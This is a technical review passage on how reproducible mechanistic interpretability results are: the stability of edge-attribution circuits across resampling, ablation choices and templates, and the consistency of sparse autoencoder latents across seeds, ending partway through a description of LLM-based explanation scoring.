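### From edge effects to a circuit

Their circuits are sets of edges. An edge is a connection through which one component reads another's output, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. Patching an edge changes what one component passes to one receiver and leaves what it passes to the others alone. If *x* is a clean prompt, *x′* its corrupted partner and *M* the metric, such as the logit difference, the effect of edge *e* on that prompt is

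$$s_e(x) = M(x) - M(x \text{ with } e \text{ patched from } x')$$

The researcher wants to know the population mean $S_e = \mathbb{E}[s_e(x)]$, the average effect over every prompt that could have been drawn, but has only $\hat{S}_e$, the average over the *n* prompts sampled.

To select a circuit from these scores, Méloux and colleagues take the 30 edges with the largest absolute scores and add more, up to 2,000, until the selection contains a path from the input to the output. If no such path appears, the search returns no circuit.

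Exact scores need a separate run of the model for every edge on every prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in the edge's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the metric responds to a tiny change in that activation:

$$s_e(x) \approx (a_e(x) - a_e(x')) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_e}$$

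This would be exact if the metric responded linearly to the patch. But if the gradient is zero at the clean prompt, EAP gives the edge a score of zero, even if a full patch would change the answer a lot. The integrated-gradients version (EAP-IG) reduces this problem by moving the input from corrupted to clean in many small steps and averaging the gradients across those steps.

### Noise in the scores

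Méloux and colleagues computed exact edge effects in GPT-2 small on two tasks, indirect object identification (IOI) and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model completes sentences such as "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" and should pick a later year. The coefficient of variation (CV) of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often near 0.5. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which approximates these effects, the CV was often above 1, so the approximation adds noise.

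The circuit depends on effects averaged over prompts, so it can be stable even when single-prompt effects have a CV of 1. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error of the average is only 10% of the mean. Edges close to the cut-off are less reliable, because small errors can change which ones are included. Suppose two edges have true mean effects of 1.00 and 0.95, both with a CV of 1 and independent errors. With 100 prompts, the weaker edge will score higher in about 36% of datasets. With 10,000 prompts, this will almost never happen.

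More prompts should therefore make circuits more stable. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits in image models became steadily more stable across repeated searches as the number of samples increased.

### How much the circuits changed

The main experiment used EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The third task was subject–verb agreement, in which the model must follow "The worker" with a singular verb and "The workers" with a plural one. Méloux and colleagues repeated the circuit search on 100 bootstrap datasets, on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts, then computed the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

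Their averages are not quite comparable. The bootstrap and new-dataset averages cover eight combinations of model and task, but the paraphrase average covers five because they didn't paraphrase the agreement task. The last two columns below use only the five that all three tests share.

| What changes | Published mean Jaccard | Mean Jaccard, same five | Mean circuit error, same five |
|---|---|---|---|
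| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The bootstrap results look even worse on the matched combinations. Stability also varied between models. For IOI, the mean bootstrap overlap was 0.67 in GPT-2 small but 0.39 and 0.34 in the two Llama models.

Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts with replacement changes a circuit more than rewriting them does. One possible reason is that a bootstrap dataset omits about 37% of the prompts and repeats others, so an unusual prompt drawn three or four times could push a borderline edge into the circuit.

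This may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. For a plain average, two bootstrap datasets should differ about as much as two fresh datasets of the same size, which is why the bootstrap works. But for IOI in the Llama models, the circuit error was 0.66 to 0.69 under the bootstrap and 0.15 to 0.22 on new datasets, which suggests that something else changed too. Méloux and colleagues used both an existing IOI dataset and a prompt generator, so the two tests may have used different kinds of prompts. Paraphrasing may also look stable because it keeps the names and years and changes only the wording.

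A fair comparison would use fresh datasets and bootstrap datasets of equal size from the same generator. Without that comparison, we can't conclude that circuits are robust to rewording but fragile under resampling.

### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and compared seven settings of the search. For each task, they measured how much the other circuits overlapped with the "median" circuit, the most typical of the seven. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one circuit had a Jaccard index of 0.086 with the median circuit. The search that produced it combined scores by taking their median instead of their sum, and patched in activations from the corrupted prompt instead of mean activations.

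The index is low partly because the circuits differ in size, with 10 edges in one and 28 in the other. They shared three edges, so the index is 3/35, but it would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained the whole of the smaller one. Still, seven of the ten edges in the smaller circuit were missing from the larger one. The two had almost the same circuit error (0.20 and 0.19), so circuit error is not a reason to prefer either.

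For the same model's IOI circuits, overlap with the median circuit fell to 0.071, but all seven circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. We can learn little about how the model does the task from low overlap between circuits that don't work, so researchers who report stability should also report the circuits' error.

When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges were ever selected, so the search was far from random. But just four edges were in more than 80% of the circuits. (The paper's text says seven, but its list of frequencies has four.)

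Researchers already knew that a circuit's score depends on the ablation method, which is how they switch off the rest of the network. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. They then rescored the IOI circuit, which had originally kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Scores were lower when they replaced the other activations with values from a single corrupted prompt instead of an average. Scores were higher when they ablated edges instead of whole components, with a median well over 100% when they also took the circuit's token positions into account.

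More data can't settle whether an edge belongs in a circuit when the answer depends on the ablation method, as a tiny model tested by Miller and colleagues shows. The model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x", and one of its edges carries only information about position. Position is the same in every prompt of the same length, so patching that edge from another prompt changes nothing, and by that method the edge doesn't belong in the circuit. Setting the edge to zero removes the information, so by that method it does belong. Both results are correct, because patching tests whether the edge carries information that differs between the prompts, while zeroing tests whether the model needs the information at all. A researcher has to decide whether working out the position is part of the task, and should state the ablation method as part of the claim.

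Changing the strength of the corruption can also change the circuit. Méloux and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small when they corrupted prompts with noise and varied its amplitude from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits was most variable at an amplitude of around 0.2. The researchers recommend testing a range of values for such a setting instead of fixing it at one.

### A less noisy score

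Some of the instability comes from the scoring formula. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a replacement called conductance-based EAP, or CEAP. If the input moves from corrupted to clean in *K* steps, and $g_k$ is the gradient at step *k*, the two scores are

$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a^K - a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

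EAP-IG gives every step equal weight. CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step.

An example adapted from their proof shows the difference. Over three steps, an activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3. The metric responds with a gradient of 1 in the first and third steps and 0 in the second, so this activation contributes 2/3 in total. CEAP gives 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9. If another activation contributes exactly 1, and both methods score it as 1, EAP-IG ranks the two in the wrong order. (The paper prints the EAP-IG scores three times too large, but the order is the same.)

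Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always gets this order right when the contributions simply add up. Real networks are more complicated, so they also tested it on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia language models. For each task, they took four subsets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, searched for circuits using each subset, and compared the circuits one template at a time. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, but they weren't consistently more faithful.

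That is a good reason to use CEAP, since it takes about the same amount of compute. But four subsets give only six pairs, and the pairs aren't independent, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. CEAP also doesn't address the choice of ablation method.

### Different sentences, different circuits

Wu and colleagues then found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts drawn from a mixture of templates. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M.

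A circuit found on one prompt can fail on another. In one example, the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" had 712 edges and the circuit for "The teachers the parent" had 754, with a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model gave the correct verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong one, but the first prompt's circuit gave the wrong form 0.22 more. The reverse swap did much less harm, reducing the correct form's lead from 0.35 to 0.26. These results come from a single selected pair of prompts.

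This result probably differs from the overlap of 0.80 under paraphrase because Méloux and colleagues averaged over many prompts before choosing edges, while Wu and colleagues chose edges for each prompt. If half the prompts use one pathway and half use another, every dataset with that mixture will give much the same average and therefore much the same circuit, even though that circuit may describe neither half well. High overlap between pooled circuits is therefore no evidence that the model has a single mechanism. A researcher can check whether it does by finding a circuit for each template separately and testing each one on the other templates' prompts.

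Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one circuit for a whole task may be unattainable, because a task can appear in countless templates. The ICML abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls it impossible, but the experiments support the weaker wording because they cover only a few simple tasks. A circuit that fails on some templates can still be useful if researchers state which templates it covers.

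### Wild scores on single prompts

A circuit that is faithful on average can score very poorly on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the IOI circuit's faithfulness scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They worry that such a circuit matches the model on average only because its errors cancel.

Wu and colleagues think the extreme scores are mostly harmless. They define unfaithfulness as

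$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

where *Q* is how much the metric changes between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. Suppose the model's change is 0.50 on one prompt and the circuit's is 0.45. Then *U* is 0.1. On another prompt the model's change is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.06, so *U* is 5. The circuit was off by 0.05 both times.

Their data fit this explanation. The worst scores came from prompts where *Q* was near zero, and the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. In one case, *U* rose from 0.27 with 31 edges to about 80 with a larger circuit, which makes no sense if *U* measures quality.

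They therefore prefer to average the changes before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did for the original IOI circuit. For the two prompts above, averaging the two values of *U* gives 2.55, almost entirely because one denominator is tiny. Dividing the totals gives 0.51/0.51, so *U* is zero and the circuit looks perfect, although it was wrong on both prompts. The mean absolute gap, here 0.05, avoids both problems and is worth reporting beside the ratio.

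Some of the bad scores on weak prompts reflect real failures of the circuit rather than an artefact. Wu and colleagues found that when the model's response is weak, the edges left out of the circuit account for a larger share of it. Prompts that the model gets wrong also often have a small or negative logit difference, and Zhang's results on IOI showed that circuits fail on many of those prompts.

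### A Jaccard index of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They stress that this is tentative.

This standard is demanding. If two circuits have 20 edges each and share *k* of them, their Jaccard index is *k*/(40 − *k*). Sharing 17 edges gives 17/23 = 0.74 and sharing 18 gives 18/22 = 0.82, so they must share at least 18 to pass. Two circuits of eight edges each must be identical, because one different edge lowers the index to 7/9 = 0.78. In the bootstrap results, GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement is the only one of the eight combinations of model and task that passes, and its circuit was a single edge under nearly every setting.

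Large circuits get higher overlap scores because they share more edges by chance. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, repeated circuit searches in five Pythia models. The mean overlap between repeats was 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest. But the smallest model's circuits contained 31% of its edges, so random circuits of that size would overlap by about 0.18. The largest model's circuits contained under 3% of its edges, so random ones would overlap by about 0.01.

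A mean can also hide two distinct circuits. If 90% of resamples give circuit A and 10% give circuit B, with no edges in common, the mean index over all pairs is about 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. This mean would pass, even though one search in ten returns an entirely different circuit. A histogram of the pairwise values would reveal the split. Méloux and colleagues saw more than one peak in some of GPT-2 small's overlap distributions.

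A score below 0.8 is therefore best treated as a warning. The circuit needs a caveat about its individual edges, but it may still work well.

### Is there a stable core?

The strongest reason to be cautious about low overlap is that the Jaccard index counts every edge equally, however large its effect. If two 20-edge circuits share 10 edges, the index is 10/30 = 0.33. If each shared edge has five times the effect of each unshared one, an index weighted by effect would be 50/70 = 0.71. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core.

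Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for circuits in five models that had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence of unrelated words. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four. Three searches for each of the five conditions in each model gave 75 circuits. The circuits' edges differed between bands, but the edges that most conditions shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

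The edges that vary between conditions still matter. The strict core, found in all five conditions, recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges unique to one condition raised accuracy by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, and the gain was almost equal in all conditions. Yet only 1% to 2% of those edges turned up in all three searches. The best reading is that the network has many interchangeable routes, the circuit needs some of them, and the search picks between them more or less at random.

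The tests were capable of detecting a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to use one of two rules depending on a cue, and the same procedure detected that the models used different parts of the network for each rule.

This result is compatible with that of Wu and colleagues, because one study changed only the words of the prompt and the other changed its structure. Both studies tested subject–verb agreement. The circuits shared a working core when only the nouns changed, but were almost separate when the template changed. These are only two studies of small models, but they suggest that new templates are a much harder test than new words.

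Low overlap alone doesn't show that two circuits are different mechanisms. Running each circuit on the other's prompts is a better test. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn against a lenient version of this test, in which a selected component may use all its outgoing edges and not just those in the circuit. The lenient version inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Reporting many circuits instead of one

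Méloux and colleagues propose describing a distribution over possible circuits, with the bootstrap circuits as a first approximation. In practice, each edge gets an inclusion frequency, the share of searches that selected it. Researchers can then draw an edge found in 95 of 100 searches differently from one found in 52.

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) tests whether a circuit survives changes to the pruning thresholds. The method prunes a single attribution graph under several combinations of thresholds and sorts the edges into three groups: those in every version, those in at least half but not all, and the rest, which it treats as noise. With 25 combinations, the edges that survived all of them had, on average, about 70 times the influence of those that survived only one. Pruning again took a fraction of a second, so the test adds little compute. But each graph describes one prompt, so an edge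 that survives every combination might still vanish with a new prompt.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) accounts for uncertainty when selecting components. It runs the search on many versions of the data with random parts deleted, includes a component only if its inclusion probability clears a threshold, and abstains on borderline cases. Over 40 seeds and 100 image classes, the resulting circuits were highly stable, partly because the rule leaves out every doubtful component. Researchers also need to test whether such a circuit still performs the task.

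Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, keep an edge only if a bootstrap interval for its score clears a threshold. Their interval is too narrow to use as a confidence interval, because the standard deviation of an edge's score across bootstrap datasets is already its standard error, and they divide it again by the square root of the number of resamples. With 100 resamples the interval is ten times too narrow, and it shrinks towards zero width as the number of resamples grows, even with no new prompts. It may still work as a filter for ranking edges.

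For slow search methods, a few repeats are better than none. Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate that their comparison needed two to five searches per condition, and the full pipeline took about 736 GPU-hours. They suggest keeping the edges that most searches select, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points. EAP and CEAP are fast enough to run on 100 resamples with small models. The resamples should draw whole templates, and the circuits should be scored on fresh prompts, whereas Méloux and colleagues measured error on the same data they had searched.

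The frequencies of single edges still don't show which edges occur together. Suppose edges A and B serve the same function, and every search finds exactly one of them, each half the time, so both have a frequency of 50%. A strict consensus would drop both and break the circuit, while a rule that keeps every edge found in at least half the searches would include both and make the circuit look larger than necessary. Publishing the full list of circuits, with one row per search and one column per edge, takes little space and lets readers spot such pairs.

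## Testing whether features survive a new training seed

Retraining an SAE can produce different latents, just as repeating a circuit search can return different edges. Suppose a researcher finds a latent that is active on legal citations. The researcher can retrain the SAE on the same language model with a new seed to test whether the latent depended on the SAE's random starting weights. Retraining the language model itself tests whether the feature comes from the model's training recipe or is peculiar to one copy.

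A language model retrained with a new seed also needs a new SAE, so a difference in features could come from either the model or the SAE. Researchers face the same problem when they train an SAE at each stage of fine-tuning to track how features change. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* proposes also retraining the SAE on the unchanged model, where any change in features comes from the SAE alone.

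### Matching latents

Latent 500 in one SAE has no special connection with latent 500 in another, because reordering an SAE's latents doesn't change what it computes. Researchers therefore match latents by comparing their directions, usually with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

The simplest rule matches each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, but several latents can end up with the same match. One-to-one assignment instead picks the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A1 has a similarity of 0.90 with B1 and 0.80 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.10 with B2. Both are closest to B1. The best one-to-one pairing is A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, which totals 1.65, compared with 1.00 for the alternative. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possible one.

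Paulo and Belrose ran this matching twice, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings paired the same two latents, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Their 30% figure comes from two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on the output of an MLP in Llama 3.1 8B. These were TopK SAEs, which keep the *k* most active latents for each token and set the rest to zero. Both were trained on the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

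In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42% of their latents. Overlap fell with more latents or a higher *k* and rose with longer training.

Paulo and Belrose then trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each run, only about 1% would have no match in any of the other eight (0.58⁸). Some latents must therefore recur in most runs and others in almost none, and a single overlap figure doesn't show this variation. Some unmatched latents also look meaningful. One activated on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

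Researchers should check that the seeds differ. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a popular public collection, started from the same seed. They think the shared seed probably helped an earlier study find matching features in neighbouring layers.

### The case for reporting consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, want researchers to report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two SAEs with *n* latents each and decoder directions $\mathbf{a}_i$ and $\mathbf{a}'_j$, it is

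$$\text{PW-MCC} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|\mathbf{a}_i \cdot \mathbf{a}'_{\pi(i)}|}{\|\mathbf{a}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{a}'_{\pi(i)}\|}$$

where π ranges over all one-to-one pairings. In words, it is the average absolute cosine similarity under the best pairing. With more than two runs, they average over all pairs of runs.

Song and colleagues argue that two SAE designs can reconstruct activations equally well and still differ greatly in consistency. Someone who reuses a public SAE's labels, or steers a model with one of its latents, usually assumes that the latent isn't specific to one training run. The case for testing consistency is persuasive for SAEs that other people will build on. For a one-off study, Song and colleagues accept that longer training may be a better use of the budget, but they want researchers who skip the consistency test to list that as a limitation.

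Their TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80 on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and 500 million training tokens. This is close to a best case, because they chose the settings that gave the highest score. Rare latents matched less well. Those active 2 to 54 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.74, compared with 0.89 for those active 1,200 to 27,000 times.

A score of 0.80 doesn't contradict the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, since the score is an average and the 42% is the share of latents above a threshold. The average is 0.80 if every latent matches at 0.80, but also if three-quarters match at 0.95 and the rest at 0.35. A histogram of the similarities would distinguish the two cases.

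An SAE's latents can match the true features well even when consistency between runs is low. In a synthetic test with 80 true features and an SAE with 160 latents, Song and colleagues found that the best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 with the true features. The PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77 because the SAE had spare latents, which each run used differently.

### How similar random directions are

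In a space with *d* dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/48, or about 0.021. But matching picks the best of many candidates. The largest of 16,384 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.98 standard deviations above the mean:

$$\frac{3.98}{\sqrt{2304}} \approx 0.083$$

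Two lists of random directions would therefore seem to agree at about 0.08. Ignoring the sign, as PW-MCC does, raises this to about 0.086, and one-to-one assignment lowers it slightly because each latent can be matched only once. This agreement depends heavily on the number of dimensions. With the same number of directions, the figure would be about 0.14 in 768 dimensions and 0.34 in 128.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* shows why this baseline is needed. For SAEs trained on stored activations with limited compute, training could look finished judging by reconstruction while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of the random level. If the random level were 0.083, that would be a score of at most about 0.084. Someone who checked only reconstruction would have thought these SAEs were ready to interpret, even though their directions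 agreed about as much as random ones. Longer training improved the agreement between decoders, but agreement in when latents were active lagged behind.

Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found the same pattern in a small 128-dimensional transformer trained on arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, while similarity between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes, to 0.73. Liu reports this as 2.44 times the random level of about 0.30. Such multiples are hard to compare across models, because perfect agreement would be 3.3 times random here and 12 times random in the Gemma example. Cohen's kappa uses a better scale, (score − random)/(1 − random), which gives 0.61 for Liu's result and about 0.76 for Song and colleagues' 0.80.

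Liu also describes a case in which stopping training at the tenth pass would have made consistency look misleadingly excellent. Restarting latents that had become inactive raised similarity to 0.888 by that pass, but similarity then fell below the level of SAEs trained without restarts.

Beating the random level is a much weaker result than recovering the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B. With 5 million tokens, the average similarity between matched decoder directions was 0.454, far above the random level of 0.08, but only 2% of the latents passed the strict test that Paulo and Belrose used. With 50 million tokens, 29% passed, even though reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's.

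Even these shares may overestimate agreement between seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely unless the two runs had started from the same weights.

The calculation above assumes that directions are spread evenly through the space. Real decoder directions cluster, which raises the similarity expected by chance. A stricter baseline would therefore use random directions with the same covariance as the real ones.

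### What unstable latents are

With two SAEs, a researcher can learn only whether a latent recurred once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, changing only the starting weights. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average was 75%. This is well above the overlap that Paulo and Belrose found, probably in part because the SAEs were smaller and the test ignored the encoder. (Nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching gave almost identical results.)

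A latent counted as stable if it recurred in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. Language models tended to describe the unstable latents in terms of word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, and the stable ones in terms of phrases and broader meanings.

To compare how much stable and unstable latents mattered, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted each kind from the SAE's reconstruction, removing four unstable latents for every stable one. This ratio more than compensates for stable latents being active about 2.4 times as often. Deleting the unstable latents still did much less damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the researchers patched the reconstruction into the model.

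This is reassuring about most of what an SAE does, but less so for safety work, because both measures are averages over ordinary text. A latent for a dangerous behaviour that appears once in a million tokens would barely affect either measure, and Song and colleagues warn that rare but important features may be the least consistent.

Although the unstable latents differed between runs, they covered much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues identified the main directions spanned by the unstable latents of one SAE, and these directions accounted for the unstable latents of other SAEs nearly as well as for that SAE's own.

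An example in four dimensions shows how this can happen. One SAE might use the four coordinate axes, and another might use these directions:

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

Each latent in the second SAE has a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5 with every axis, so no latents match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same space. Sparsity is supposed to distinguish the two sets, because an activation that lies along one axis needs only one latent in the first SAE but four in the second. If the activations have no preferred axes, sparsity can't distinguish them.

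Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

### Failure, free choice or subspace

Part of the disagreement between seeds is plainly a failure of the method. Ghosh et al. and Liu both found that undertrained SAEs disagree more. Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee correct latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance in synthetic data while recovering almost none of the true features. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* argues that the training objective can reward merging features, splitting them or settling on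 alternatives that depend on the seed. If so, more data won't fix the problem. Consistent with this, the unstable share in the GPT-2 experiments leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

There is also evidence that several sets of latents can be equally good. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, kept the ones that recurred most, and built a new SAE from them. After brief tuning, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, so the unstable latents of any one run are largely replaceable. But further training made some of the stable latents less stable, presumably because this helped reconstruction, so unstable latents aren't useless.

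Reporting subspaces makes most sense when researchers can say what the subspace represents. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example from Mistral-7B, where the months of the year form a ring. Moving an activation around the ring changes the model's calendar predictions. An ordinary SAE spreads the months over at least a dozen latents, while an SAE built from small subspaces captures the whole ring in one group but reconstructs activations somewhat less accurately. Training with another seed could easily divide the ring at different points, in which case it makes more sense to report the ring than the individual latents.

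The unstable latents in GPT-2 are a much weaker case. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they use, was 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. Part of that gap may arise because there are fewer unstable latents. A subspace with hundreds of dimensions is also far too large to interpret as one feature. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable latent comes from a free choice of axes. For now, researchers should report a subspace when they can name it and test it by intervention, and otherwise report the latent as unstable.

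The type of SAE also matters, but studies disagree about which types are more stable. In GPT-2, 0.3% of latents were unstable in standard ReLU SAEs, compared with 9.8% in TopK SAEs at similar sparsity, but the ReLU SAEs explained less of the variance (83% compared with 89%). Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable. Song and colleagues found the reverse in Pythia-160M, where TopK SAEs were among the most consistent and standard SAEs had many rare, poorly matched latents. The studies used different models, settings and measures, so choosing a type of SAE for its stability requires measuring that stability first.

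### Retraining the language model

Trott studied attention heads without using SAEs. The study needed no new training because the developers of the Pythia models had already released copies trained from different seeds. Trott scored each head by the average share of attention it gave to the previous token, then tracked each model's highest score through training.

These curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The correlations are less impressive than they sound, because any two curves that start low, rise steeply and level off will be strongly correlated. The timing of the rise is better evidence. It generally came between about 500 and 2,000 training steps. In that period, each saved copy of a model has had roughly twice as many steps as the one before, so the timing agrees at least to within a factor of two. Larger models started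 slightly earlier and reached higher peaks.

Position was less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 under some seeds and layer 4 under others. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect it to match across seeds. Because "the same head" can mean several things, Trott suggests stating whether the claim is about function, position, time of appearance, connections to other components or the geometry of the weights. Trott regards function as the minimum standard but measured only where the heads attend, so these heads might still have different functions in different seeds.

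*PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, so researchers can repeat such studies without training new language models. Comparing SAEs across these models requires a different matching method because models trained from different seeds may use different directions for the same feature. Cosine similarity between decoders could therefore be near the random level even if the features were identical. Researchers can instead run both models on the same text and match latents by when they are active.

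### How many seeds to train

Three seeds are a sensible minimum for anyone who trains their own SAEs. Song and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough for a stable estimate of the average PW-MCC, which is plausible because each comparison averages over thousands of latents. Matching latents takes little compute compared with training, and their largest case, with 65,536 latents, took a few hours on an ordinary processor. Researchers can also use the same three SAEs to measure how much benchmark scores vary with the seed.

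Three seeds say much less about any single latent. If a latent recurs in all *n* of the other runs, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its chance of recurring is $0.05^{1/n}$:

| SAEs trained | Latent recurs in | Lower bound on its chance of recurring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 of 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 4 of 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 of 9 | 72% |
| 60 | 59 of 59 | 95% |

These bounds are pessimistic for SAEs like those trained on GPT-2, where over half of the latents recurred with almost every seed. Five seeds are a reasonable target for a paper whose main claim is about a few named latents.

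The paper should then state:

- what differed between the runs (starting weights, data order or both) and how many tokens each SAE saw;
- the matching rule, including the threshold and whether it used the encoder, the decoder or both;
- the similarity for every pair of runs, next to the random level, with a histogram over latents;
- how often matched latents are active on the same tokens of held-out text;
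- for each latent named in the paper, the number of runs in which it recurred.

Every run needs to be trained in full, because short runs understate agreement. Smaller SAEs can't stand in for large ones, since they tend to agree more. A researcher who can train only one large SAE, or who downloads one, should say that its consistency is unknown and test the important latents on the language model directly. If steering along a latent's direction reliably changes the model's behaviour on fresh prompts, that result holds even if no other SAE finds the same direction, though it doesn't show that the latent is one of the model's own units.

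## Scoring feature explanations with a language model

A latent that recurs in every training run still needs a description. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, and the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Researchers now describe and score SAE latents in the same way, and often use the average score to compare SAE designs. This comparison makes sense only if the scores would be similar with other texts or another describing model.

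### From activations to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline with three steps:

1. *Collect activating text.* Run the language model and the SAE over a large body of text (here 10 million tokens) and record where each latent is active.
2. *Describe the latent.* Show an explainer model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. One latent was active on "return", "retreat" and "go back". The explainer described it as words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.
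3. *Score the description.* Give a scorer model the description and other texts, without the activations. Compare its predictions with what the latent actually did.

A language model's description of a feature depends on which excerpts the model is shown. Using only the excerpts that activate the feature most strongly leaves out weaker cases, but Paulo and colleagues found that sampling evenly across all activation strengths can produce a description too vague to be useful.

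There are several ways to do the scoring, of which four matter here:

- *Simulation.* This is the correlation between predicted and actual activity that Cunningham and colleagues used, computed over tokens. Chance is 0.
- *Detection.* The scorer sees a mixture of activating and random texts and says which ones activate the latent. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance. With yes-or-no answers, this is the average of two shares: activating texts accepted and other texts rejected.
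- *Fuzzing.* Some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer says whether the marks are in the right places. This is also an AUC.
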